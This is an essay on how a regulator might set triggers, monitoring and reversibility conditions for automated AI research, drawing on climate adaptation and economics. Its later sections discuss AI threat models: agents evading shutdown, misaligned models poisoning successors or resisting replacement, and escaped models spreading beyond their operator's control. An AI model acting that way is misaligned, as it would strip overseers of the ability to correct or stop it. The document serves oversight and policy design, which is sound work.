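The Delta Programme's plan allows for 0.35 to 1 m of sea-level rise by 2100. Its standing group of experts warned that Antarctic ice loss could push the sea beyond that range, and the programme commissioned an assessment of the consequences. In the extreme scenarios, the sea off the Dutch coast typically rises 1.1 m by 2100 with moderate warming and 1.95 m with high emissions. A defence built for another 0.5 m of rise could then last 10 years instead of 65. Under a later, milder set of projections, it would still last only about 25 years.

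The Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam, now closes about once every 15 years. With 1 m of sea-level rise it would close three times a year, and with 1.5 m it would close 30 times a year. So closures can accelerate sharply even if the sea rises steadily.

Suppose the government wants to replace the barrier by the time it has to close more than once a year. Under the plan's own scenarios, that point comes around 2075 at the earliest, but with rapid ice loss it could come around 2060. Planning and building a replacement takes about 30 years, so to be ready for rapid ice loss the government would have to decide by about 2030. The extreme scenarios look almost the same as the ordinary ones until 2050, so officials who wait for tide gauges to show which scenario they are in would decide about 20 years too late.

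Acceleration can also change which measures make sense, although planners had assumed that a new projection would only change the dates on a pathway map. With rapid ice loss, the Dutch might have to start preparing for 1.5 m of sea-level rise before they had finished the works for 1 m, so it might be better to skip the smaller project. A regulator could face the same problem if a company was ready for Stage 3 while auditors were still testing its Stage 2 safeguards.

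### Small floods as a warning of large ones

Planners can get earlier notice by counting smaller events. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018) tried this with New Zealand tide records in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*. They set the failure threshold at five floods in ten years at a level now reached about once a century. The trigger is five floods in ten years at a lower level, now reached about once in 20 years. A signal that comes before the trigger uses a level that is lower still, now reached about once in five or six years.

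Across the six sites and all sea-level scenarios, the median start of the ten-year period is 2030 for the early signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the failure threshold. That leaves 11 years to act after the trigger, which is enough to raise some buildings but not to build a large barrier.

The order of events is also uncertain. Stephens and colleagues are 80% confident that the early signal will come before the failure threshold, but only 50% confident that the trigger will. They found it hard to choose a trigger that would reliably come in time without coming decades too soon. The same settings failed in Zanzibar, where extreme water levels are only slightly above ordinary high tides. A small rise in the sea there turns rare floods into common ones, and the early signals are already occurring. Regulators should likewise be wary of copying a trigger from one AI company to another.

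Blocked agent actions may be AI companies' counterpart to small floods. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures, says that agents made more than a billion decisions in August. A monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000 in the month. With that many cases, a change could show within days. But a better monitor would also block more actions, so the regulator would need planted tests to tell whether the agents or the monitor had changed.

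### Returns to research effort

Whether AI progress speeds up on its own depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort. In a steadily growing field, *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour.

Suppose research labour grows by 20% a year and *r* is 1.4, so that software improves by 28% a year. While people do the research, the process stops there, because better software does not produce more people. Once AI does all the research, a 28% improvement in software amounts to 28% more labour. That supports software growth of 39%, which again adds to the labour. If *r* is 0.7, growth falls from 20% to 14% to 10%, and the acceleration dies out. The real process is continuous, but 1 is the dividing line for the same reason.

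Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. At the tenfold pace that the average values imply after about 17 months, a year of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks. Their equation for software growth has a simple solution with those values, where *t* is the number of months since AI took over all the research:

pace = starting pace ÷ (1 − *t*/19)

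The pace doubles after nine and a half months. The formula gives an infinite pace at 19 months, which is impossible, so it is useful only well before then.

By this formula, a trigger based on pace would give the regulator little time to respond. With a trigger at 1.5 times the old pace and a failure threshold at 2, as suggested earlier for Anthropic, the regulator would have about three months between them. A response that took six months would need a trigger at 1.23, but METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so nobody could reliably tell 1.23 from no acceleration. If the regulator instead waited for a reading of 2, the pace would be more than five times the original by the time the six-month response was ready.

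These times depend on how fast software improves at the start. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses about six months, which lies between its estimate of eight months for training efficiency and a more aggressive estimate of four months for the cost of running models. With a first doubling of six months, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. The delay helps, but the regulator would still have only about four months between readings of 1.5 and 2.

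### What could slow the loop

There are good reasons to doubt that *r* would stay so high. The estimates use the number of published authors as a stand-in for research labour. Fast growth in computing power may also have inflated them, because some ideas are much more valuable at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*.

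Computing power may be the most serious limit. Chan and colleagues cite data suggesting that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this obstacle by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and automated researchers may learn to do this better, though nobody knows whether that will be enough.

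Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. But biology depends more on slow and expensive experiments, so an acceleration in AI research might carry over to it more slowly.

Developers can avoid some of the wait for long training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model, and Forethought expects better algorithms to shorten the runs. It is unclear how much time either method can save.

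Tasks that resist automation can limit the gain even when AI does everything else instantly. In Kwa's example, if work other than coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace it, faster coding can at most double output. The maximum speedup is 1 ÷ (share of work left to people), so research could be at most 1.35 times as fast with AI doing 26% of the work, four times as fast at 75%, and ten times as fast at 90%. A signpost that measures the automated share will therefore seem to level off near 100%, just as the possible acceleration becomes largest.

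Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay from 2025, argued that AI research depends on messy data and intuition, and that companies have too little computing power to give automated researchers unrestricted use of it. It predicted much progress but no obvious acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled counts against that forecast, though scarce computing power could still prevent several more doublings. A commenter on the essay replied that AI systems able to outperform people at research as a whole would also be better at the messy parts. This is true by definition, but it does not show how long such systems will take to build.

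On this evidence, a regulator would be unwise to assume that *r* is below 1 and unjustified in assuming that it will stay at 1.4. The regulator needs triggers that work if *r* stays at 1.4 and are not too burdensome if it is below 1.

### From 1% to 26%

The share of research that AI does at Anthropic with only high-level supervision went from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Suppose a regulator wants new safeguards in place before the share reaches 90%, and that doing so takes six months, two for officials to decide and four for the company to install the safeguards.

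The share has risen 5 points a month, so the rule for steady change sets the trigger at 90 − (5 × 6), or 60%. But new methods often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as little remains to convert. The usual formula for this S-shaped path is the logistic curve, on which the log-odds of the share, ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), rise by the same amount every month.

1. The log-odds are −4.60 at 1% and −1.05 at 26%. They rose by 3.55 in five months, or 0.71 a month.
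2. Three months later they reach 1.08, which is a share of about 75%. A regulator who received quarterly reports would see 26% in one and 75% in the next.
3. At 90% the log-odds are 2.20. Six months earlier they were 2.20 − (6 × 0.71), or about −2.06, which is a share of about 11%.

The trigger therefore had to be at about 11%. If each published figure describes the start of its month, the share passed 11% in mid-June 2026 and will pass 90% in mid-December. A regulator with a trigger at 60% would have started in early October and finished in April, more than three months late.

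Publication takes time as well. Anthropic released the August figure in mid-September, by which time the curve had reached 52%.

This illustration uses two data points and is not a forecast. Small changes in the data change the result a lot. IT之家 gives the earlier figure as under 1% in February. If the share was exactly 1%, the log-odds rose by only 0.59 a month, and the trigger should have been about 21%. If it was 0.5%, the rate was again 0.71.

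The curve also assumes that AI can eventually take over all the work. A curve that levels off at 50%, on the assumption that half the work cannot be automated, fits the same two points equally well. It would give about 46% in November and never reach 90%. The measurement also has weaknesses, because Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks and used one copy of Claude to study how they were done and another to grade how automated they were. The second copy graded none of the work as fully autonomous.

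Newer evidence provides only an indirect check. The doubling of pace that METR measured, using data to late October, is compatible with fast automation but can't be converted into a share of work. Mowshowitz concludes from METR's assessment that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. This roughly matches the steeper curve but depends just as much on recent trends continuing. A figure for November would be far more useful. One near 75% would support the first curve, while one near 46% would suggest that automation was reaching its limits.

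### False alarms and missed alarms

Moving the trigger earlier reduces the risk of a missed alarm, which lets research continue past the failure threshold. It also increases the risk of a false alarm, which restricts research that was not about to cause trouble.

A trigger based only on the pace of AI progress would probably have given a false alarm already. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, enough to set off a trigger at 1.5 times the old pace. The speedup coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, well before AI was doing much of the research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025 too.

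The measured acceleration can also depend heavily on where the trend is split. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two calculations Anthropic made after Mythos Preview. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast when the trend was split at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast when it was split one model later, at Opus 4.6. Only the second result would reach a trigger set at 2.

Anthropic may also have missed a warning in July, if METR is right to suspect that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Months earlier, in a review of the February risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A trigger set at full automation would have the same flaw.

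Developers can also miss an alarm by misjudging how staff productivity affects overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take productivity gains about ten times larger than it had observed, or about 40-fold given the fourfold gain its employees reported. Redwood Research guessed that about a fivefold gain would be enough, which would put the reported gain very close to the doubling point instead of far below it.

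Better access would help settle such disputes but would not end them. METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain even after seeing the private evidence, so the regulator will have to act on probabilities. If a missed alarm would do nine times as much harm as a false one, it makes sense to respond whenever the chance of a real acceleration is above 10%. People will dispute that ratio, but they may still agree to make the response less burdensome, which reduces the harm from a false alarm and justifies acting on weaker evidence.

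### Ways to gain time

There are five main ways to deal with an accelerating signpost. The table applies each one to the first curve, with the goal of having a response in place before the signpost reaches 90%. The prepared response and the automatic pause both assume continuous monitoring.

| Remedy | Where the trigger goes | False alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trigger, with quarterly reports | 1.5% | Very common | Limits on research that may never accelerate |
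| Continuous monitoring | 11% | Common | Outside staff with access to company secrets |
| Response prepared in advance | 69% | Less common | Safeguards that may never be needed |
| Automatic pause within a week | 88% | Least common, but each one stops the work | Idle staff and interrupted projects |
| Cap of 5 points a month | 60% | Few, but the cap always applies | Slower progress even if the danger is imaginary |

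Setting the trigger earlier is the simplest remedy, but probably the worst one to rely on. A quarterly report can be three months out of date by the time the next one arrives, so a six-month response needs nine months' notice, and the trigger has to be lowered to 1.5%. At that level, a few misclassified projects could set it off, and it would also go off in the scenario where automation stalls at 50%.

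Continuous monitoring saves those three months. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They could take readings every week, but more frequent readings create more chances for error. If each reading has a 1% chance of wrongly crossing the trigger, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 4% with quarterly readings and 41% with weekly ones. Requiring two consecutive readings across the trigger cuts the weekly figure to about 0.5% and adds a delay of only a week, provided the errors are independent, but it doesn't help if the method is wrong every time.

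Preparing the response in advance gains more time than monitoring more closely. If the company has already installed and tested the safeguards, only the two months for the decision remain, and the trigger can move from 11% to 69%. By then the regulator would have much better evidence that automation would not stall at 50%. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. For example, they suggest that data centre operators and AI companies develop ways to pause particular research workloads. The preparation may go unused, but it interferes less with research than an early restriction.

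An automatic pause also removes the two months of deliberation. It works best when the danger grows quickly and the measurement that triggers the pause is hard to get wrong. The pace of capability growth is a poor trigger because one unusual model or one choice of statistical method could halt a company's work. Limiting the pause to perhaps two weeks would reduce the harm from a false alarm while giving evaluators time to check the measurement and officials time to decide whether to extend the pause.

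A cap on speed makes the change steady again, so the old subtraction works. If the share may rise by no more than 5 points a month, the trigger is 60%. The regulator no longer has to guess *r*, because the cap limits the acceleration whatever its cause. The cap may rarely affect anyone if automation would have stalled anyway. But if fast automation turned out to be safe, the cap would delay its benefits for no gain, and a company that accepted it alone would fall behind its rivals. The regulator would also have to detect breaches quickly. If inspectors checked only once a quarter, most of a quarter's acceleration could happen before anyone noticed.

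For automated AI research, the best combination is probably continuous monitoring with prepared responses, plus a loose cap from Stage 3 onwards. Automatic pauses are better kept for clear failures, such as an unauthorised training run. Early triggers can still start small steps, such as a study or an extra audit, where a false alarm does little harm.

### When a late response can still work

Even a well-designed trigger will sometimes be late. If a regulator had started a six-month response when Anthropic published the 26% figure in mid-September, the safeguards would be ready in mid-March 2027, three months after the first curve passes 90%. Whether this delay matters depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent.

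Climate scientists have studied this for tipping points in nature, which differ from the failure thresholds of a plan. Past such a point, part of the climate system starts to move into a different state and may not return. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, show with simple models that temperatures can exceed a threshold for a while without causing the change. Their approximate condition for a safe overshoot is

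relative overshoot < 16 × (recovery time ÷ time above the threshold)²

The relative overshoot is how far the temperature exceeds the threshold, divided by how far below the threshold it finally settles. The recovery time is how long the system takes to return to normal after a small disturbance. Doubling the time above the threshold cuts the safe overshoot to a quarter.

Ritchie and colleagues apply this to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. They assume its threshold is 4 °C of global warming. In one run, warming exceeds the threshold by only 1 °C but takes about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, and the circulation collapses. In another, warming exceeds the threshold by 2 °C but settles within 1,150 years, and the circulation recovers. The Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon react much faster, so warming can safely exceed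 their thresholds for only years or decades.

In the AI case, some failures are slow and some are almost immediate. If reviewers fall behind for two weeks, they may be able to stop the agents, read the logs and correct the mistakes. If agents copy a dangerous model to computers outside the company's control, a response the next day may be too late. Nobody has measured recovery times for an AI company, so the formula cannot give a safe number of days. If *r* is above 1, the time available would also shrink as the pace increased.

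In the successful run, the circulation began to recover only after warming had fallen well below 4 °C. A regulator that acts late may similarly need a stricter limit than would have worked earlier. Bringing the automated share back from 95% to 89% might achieve little if the staff who used to check the work had left or lost practice.

Companies could also use the possibility of a safe overshoot as an excuse for delay. Lade, a researcher quoted by Mongabay (2021), worried that people would misread the climate result to mean they could wait a century or more. Cox, a co-author of that result, concluded instead that slowing and reversing warming is worthwhile even after a threshold has passed. A permission can guard against such delay by stating in advance how late the response to each failure may be. The allowed delay should be zero for the theft or escape of a dangerous model.

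## Keeping the permission reversible

A regulator can easily withdraw a permission, but that does not undo what the research has already done. In the four-stage example, a company that fails at Stage 4 has to return to Stage 2, where people choose the research questions. To do that, it needs an older model it can trust and researchers who still know how to choose questions. If thieves have already copied its newest model, returning to Stage 2 will not recover the copy. Before granting a permission, the regulator should therefore ask how much of the research's effect could be reversed. Economists have studied decisions that are hard to reverse since the 1970s, starting with decisions about land.

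### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. An owner who preserves a valley can still build on it next year, but an owner who builds on it cannot restore it. If better information arrives in the meantime, only the first owner can use it. The option value is what that opportunity is worth:

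option value = average result of choosing after learning − result of choosing now on the averages

Both terms assume that nobody builds in the first year. The difference between them is never negative, because people can always ignore new information. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the difference also does not depend on a dislike of risk. Even a risk-neutral planner should therefore count it.

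Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies the same reasoning to companies, and Fisher shows that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year the price will permanently be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, the output of a factory built now is worth $1,100 on average, for a profit of $100. A company that waits a year will build only if the price rises. This gives it a 50% chance of a $650 profit, which is worth about $295 today, almost three times the profit from building now.

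Delay can also do irreversible harm. Pindyck (2006) explains in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that pollution may do permanent damage, which favours acting early. But a policy against pollution also spends money that nobody can recover, such as the price of scrubbers for a coal plant, and this favours waiting to see whether the policy is needed. Refusing to permit AI research does permanent harm too, because people who die before a cure arrives, as Amodei's father did, gain nothing if the regulator later changes its mind.

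*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's view that an irreversible action can still be the right one. Irreversibility reduces the action's expected benefit, and people then weigh that benefit against the costs as usual.

### A permission over two periods

Suppose automated research yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. With probability 0.1 it proves dangerous, and the regulator discovers this at the end of the first period. Stopping the research then means a loss of 5. If stopping fails, which happens with probability *q*, the loss is 1,000. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how reliable a shutdown has to be.

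Permitting the research now yields a benefit of 1 in the first period and, if the research is safe, another 1 in the second. If it is dangerous, society loses 5 when stopping works and 1,000 when it fails.

value of permitting now = 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × [5 × (1 − *q*) + 1,000 × *q*] = 1.4 − 99.5*q*

Suppose the regulator would learn of the danger even without permitting the research, perhaps by testing existing models. It could refuse permission in the first period and grant it in the second only if the research is safe, which is worth 0.9. Permitting now is better only if 1.4 − 99.5*q* is more than 0.9, which requires *q* to be below 0.5 ÷ 99.5, or about 0.5%. Stopping would therefore have to work in about 199 of every 200 dangerous cases.

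Arrow and Fisher identified the mistake of deciding as if nothing more will be learned. Officials who made this mistake would compare permitting now with never permitting, which is worth 0, and would accept any *q* up to 1.4%. If *q* were 1%, they would grant a permission worth about 0.4 when waiting was worth 0.9.

If only the research itself can reveal the danger, the regulator learns nothing by waiting, so it has to choose between permitting the research and refusing it permanently. Permitting is better if 1.4 − 99.5*q* is above 0, so *q* has to be below 1.4 ÷ 99.5, or about 1.4%.

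For a loss of *L* instead of 1,000, the two limits are 5 ÷ (*L* − 5) and 14 ÷ (*L* − 5).

| Loss if stopping fails | Highest acceptable *q* if the regulator would learn anyway | Highest acceptable *q* if only the research reveals the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.014% |

People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be will therefore disagree almost as widely about how reliable a shutdown must be. They may also disagree about the benefits. If each period of research is worth 3 because it saves people who would die during a delay, the limits for a loss of 1,000 rise to about 2.5% and 5.2%. If the loss from a successful stop rises from 5 to 10, a regulator that would learn anyway has no reason to permit the research early, even if stopping never fails.

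Fisher and Hanemann call the two cases "independent" and "dependent" learning, and treat which one applies as a question of fact. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone cutting down the forest. Automated research probably involves both kinds of learning. Outside testers can check a company's monitoring and its protection against theft before agents receive more authority. But how agents behave after months of choosing their own research questions may only become clear once they have done it.

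Even then, the regulator may not need to permit the whole programme to find out. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats a limited pilot as a way to spend money on learning while keeping the later choice open. It also repeats a warning from earlier work that a real option needs a credible right to act later and a limit on losses.

A small experiment with a model that could escape may be no safer than a large one. Suppose a pilot at a tenth of full scale yields 0.1, loses 0.5 if stopped and reveals any danger. If *q* is 1% for the full programme but 0.2% for the pilot, the pilot is worth about 0.75 and the full programme about 0.4. But if the pilot is just as hard to stop as the full programme and could do the same 1,000 of damage, its value is slightly negative.

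### Building behind the levee

Stopping also tends to get harder over time, because people build around whatever they expect to continue. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) quotes an old example from the economists Kydland and Prescott. A government would prefer that nobody live on a flood plain, but people build houses there because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, and the government then has to pay for levees.

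American records support the idea that protection attracts building. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas that had no levees. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combines data on thousands of levee systems with about 70 years of land-use records. It finds that urban growth sped up more behind new levees than in the surrounding areas.

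A levee can therefore leave people with more to lose if it fails. UC Davis describes a study of the Sny Island levee system on the Mississippi. The levees prevent about $51 million of flood damage a year, but up to a third of the homes behind them were at higher risk of flood damage than they would have been without the levees, because a levee failure is so destructive.

*Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) models how residents and developers would respond to the government's proposed sea wall, and finds that they would rely on government protection and stay near the coast even in the long run. Dutch planners have fewer places to retreat to. According to *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms*, 62% of the country's urban area already lies behind embankments.

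Governments can weaken this kind of lock-in. Ding and colleagues think American regulation may have gradually reversed the extra growth behind levees, and Hsiao finds that incentives to move inland would help. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that can commit to a long-term plan builds levees but lets them gradually wear out. One that cannot commit builds a much larger system, and three to four times as many people move onto the flood plain.

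A regulator that issues temporary permissions has the same problem. If AI companies expect every renewal to go through, they will sign contracts, build data centres and let staff go. Officials will then find it painful to refuse renewal, as the companies expected. An expiry date prevents this only if companies believe the regulator will enforce it.

### What automated research may leave behind

Some effects of automated research would be easy to reverse, and others would be permanent from the first day. The ratings below are rough judgements.

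| Effect | Can anyone undo it? | Who would have to act | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or published model weights | No | Potential victims can only improve their defences | Permanent |
| Research methods known to outsiders | No | Nobody can make people forget them | Until better methods replace them |
| Lost human expertise | Mostly, while some experts remain | The company and its staff | Months to years |
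| Sunk investment and dependence | Yes, at a cost | The company, its customers and perhaps the government | Weeks to years |
| Flaws passed to successor models | Yes, if a sound earlier model survives | The company, with outside evaluators | Days to switch back, months to retrain |
| Systems outside their operator's control | Only if people find every copy | Data centre operators, other companies and governments | Unknown |

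A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights to itself can withdraw the model from everybody in minutes, but not after it has published them or a thief has copied them. The Institute for Progress wants federal agencies to agree on security guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. It also wants the agencies to help companies counter distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers and can gain some of that model's abilities without stealing the weights.

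Research methods are even harder to contain, because researchers who change jobs can take ideas with them without copying any files. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Open models presumably catch up partly through independent discovery, which secrecy cannot prevent. If a regulator withdraws a permission, others may therefore still obtain the advance within a few months.

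Lost expertise is less permanent, but people may not recover it on their own. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models workers who tend to copy more successful colleagues. Their skill grows when they work without AI and fades when they rely on it. If expert work without AI is worth 1, a group of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, they return to independent work only if AI-assisted work is worth less than about 0.32, because anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and colleagues see little reason to follow. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold for returning rises to 0.49.

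In this model, a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave a population dependent on AI after the advantage has gone. A temporary permission could do the same. The model is very simple, and it assumes that AI-assisted work is equally good whatever the user's own skill, which is unlikely in research. But Lambiotte cites some evidence of the underlying effect, a report that experienced endoscopists lost skill after routinely using AI.

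Sunk investment is mainly a financial problem. A company that loses a permission can move its chips to other work. However, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the research could restart at a faster pace. Dependence can also be a safety problem. If agents also maintain the company's security software or monitoring, shutting them all down may remove protections that the company needs during the shutdown.

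Flaws in successor models may be reversible only for a while. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those people intended, could "poison" the models they help to build. For example, an agent that prepares training data or grades a new model's answers might pass on a habit of hiding mistakes. The company could switch back to an older model within days, but it would have to know which model was the last one without the flaw.

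The records may be too long for people to find out by reading them. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A team of 1,000 full-time researchers could read about 100 million words a day, so they would need more than 20 years to read one day's output. They would have to rely on automated summaries, which might come from models with the same flaw.

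Lermen also argues that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could resist correction and prevent its own replacement. The company might then be unable to switch back, retrain or pause. The argument is about strongly superhuman systems, and no experiment has tested it on one. It still matters for the order of the stages, because a company has to secure its means of going back before it builds a model that might interfere with them.

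Systems outside their operator's control are the hardest case to judge. Chan and colleagues think future systems might form persistent networks on other people's computers. The company that built them could not switch those computers off, and investigators could never be sure they had found every copy. The July 2026 Hugging Face incident is evidence that containment can fail at a leading company, although the immediate consequences were limited (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

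### Preserving a way back

The permanent effects need to be prevented, which is another reason to require protection against theft at an early stage. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring certain tests and uses of automated research systems to be run on isolated networks, which would make both theft and escape harder. For the other effects, the regulator can require the company, as a condition of each stage, to keep the means to reverse them.

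The company should keep older models in working order, along with their weights, training data, code, and test results, and at least one copy of all this that agents cannot alter. Keeping the last model from before each increase in the agents' authority is better than keeping only the previous two or three models, because a flaw could have entered before those. For example, a company entering Stage 3 would keep the final model it built at Stage 2, when people still chose the questions. It should also use that model for a small share of current work, or it may discover in an emergency that the model no longer runs with its newer software.

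It also needs people who can take over. Suppose a company can spare a fifth of its research time for work without AI. It could have everyone work without AI one day a week, or have a fifth of its researchers do so all the time. In Lambiotte's model, average skill ends up at about 20% of an expert's either way. But the weekly rotation leaves everyone at roughly that level, while the permanent team consists of experts, so a company that has to replace its agents at short notice is better off with the permanent team. To keep its expertise current, the team should study the company's newest systems and sometimes repeat the agents' experiments.

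If the company has no such team, recovery will be slow. In the model, a person who returns to independent work closes a fixed share of the remaining gap in skill each period. If researchers regain half of what they lost in six months, they will regain three quarters in a year and need about 20 months to regain 90%. They would still be relearning long after a three-month permission had expired.

Companies will probably keep fewer of these people than society would want. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models users who value their own retained abilities less than society does, because other people also benefit from having someone who can diagnose an unfamiliar problem. Where AI replaces human practice, these users adopt more AI than is best for everyone. Some human practice is redundant, so the regulator need not preserve every skill. It could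 require a team large enough to run the stage the company would have to return to.

To limit dependence, the permission could require the company to warn customers and investors that the research may stop on the expiry date. It could also bar compensation for spending that assumed a renewal. The company should keep its security and monitoring separate from the research agents, so that it can stop the agents without losing either.

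Finally, the company should rehearse a shutdown. Auditors would choose when a full rehearsal began and give staff no warning. Staff would stop the agents, confirm with data centre operators that nothing was still running, restore the older model and hand the next week's work to the human team. The auditors would time each step. Chan and colleagues also recommend emergency plans and war games for governments, which would have to coordinate the response if a system spread beyond one company.

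Rehearsals would reveal slow procedures and missing passwords, but they cannot easily show that *q* is low enough. Even if every rehearsal succeeds, the company needs about 600 to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.5%, which would take more than 11 years at one a week. A limit of 1.4% would require about 210 rehearsals, or four years.

The company could collect evidence faster by stopping a few randomly chosen agents every hour. But the most important case is an agent that tries to avoid shutdown, and most of those agents would not be trying. Testers would have to instruct some agents in an isolated network to evade shutdown, and see whether staff could still stop them. Without hundreds of successful trials like this, a regulator that accepts the 1,000 loss in the example cannot claim from testing alone that stopping is reliable enough. It would need other grounds, such as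 physical isolation, or it should keep the agents at a stage where a failed shutdown could do much less damage.

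## Making sure the trigger is acted on

A company that has rehearsed a shutdown still needs someone to order a real one. Climate authorities offer little evidence about whether someone will, because they have rarely faced a costly change of plan. AI companies and drug regulators have more experience, since they set conditions in advance and have had to decide what to do when a profitable product nearly failed to meet those conditions.

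### What the AI companies promised

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. The company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It added automated research in October 2024, and by March 2025 it had two thresholds:

- A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic would then need strong protection against theft, and a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.
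- Models could speed up progress so much that one year brought as much as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic would then need stronger security still.

Anthropic loosened parts of this policy as its models improved. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring the first level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it concluded, relying mainly on the survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first threshold. That month it also rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. In return, it committed to publishing regular risk reports, which have given outsiders much more to examine.

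Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes the rewrite as abandoning promises to pause unsafe development and removing key tripwires for self-improvement. The institute campaigns against Anthropic's research programme, but it has a point about the tripwires. By August the company's trigger was progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, rather than a model's ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. The second threshold of 2025 also required a doubling, but of the average rate. If both versions measure the same kind of progress, the new threshold is at least as high as that one and probably higher. It also gives a later warning than the entry-level test, because a company can check whether a model does a junior researcher's job before progress has doubled.

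Anthropic has since added a restriction that does not depend on measuring pace. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed laws that include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

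Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, so the waits would total 12 weeks. The rule is still better designed than the thresholds in one respect, because an outsider can check it with only two dates and an honest definition of a model that advances the frontier.

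### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, covered self-improvement under model autonomy. The April 2025 version made it a separate category with two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to their 2024 baseline, as much as giving each of them a mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must have stronger security at High, and at Critical it must also halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

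This is a clearer promise to stop than Anthropic's current one, but the 2025 version also has an exception. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI can argue that a strict rule achieves little if equally dangerous systems are already available elsewhere. The objection is that the least careful company then helps set everyone's standard, and OpenAI alone judges whether it has met the four conditions.

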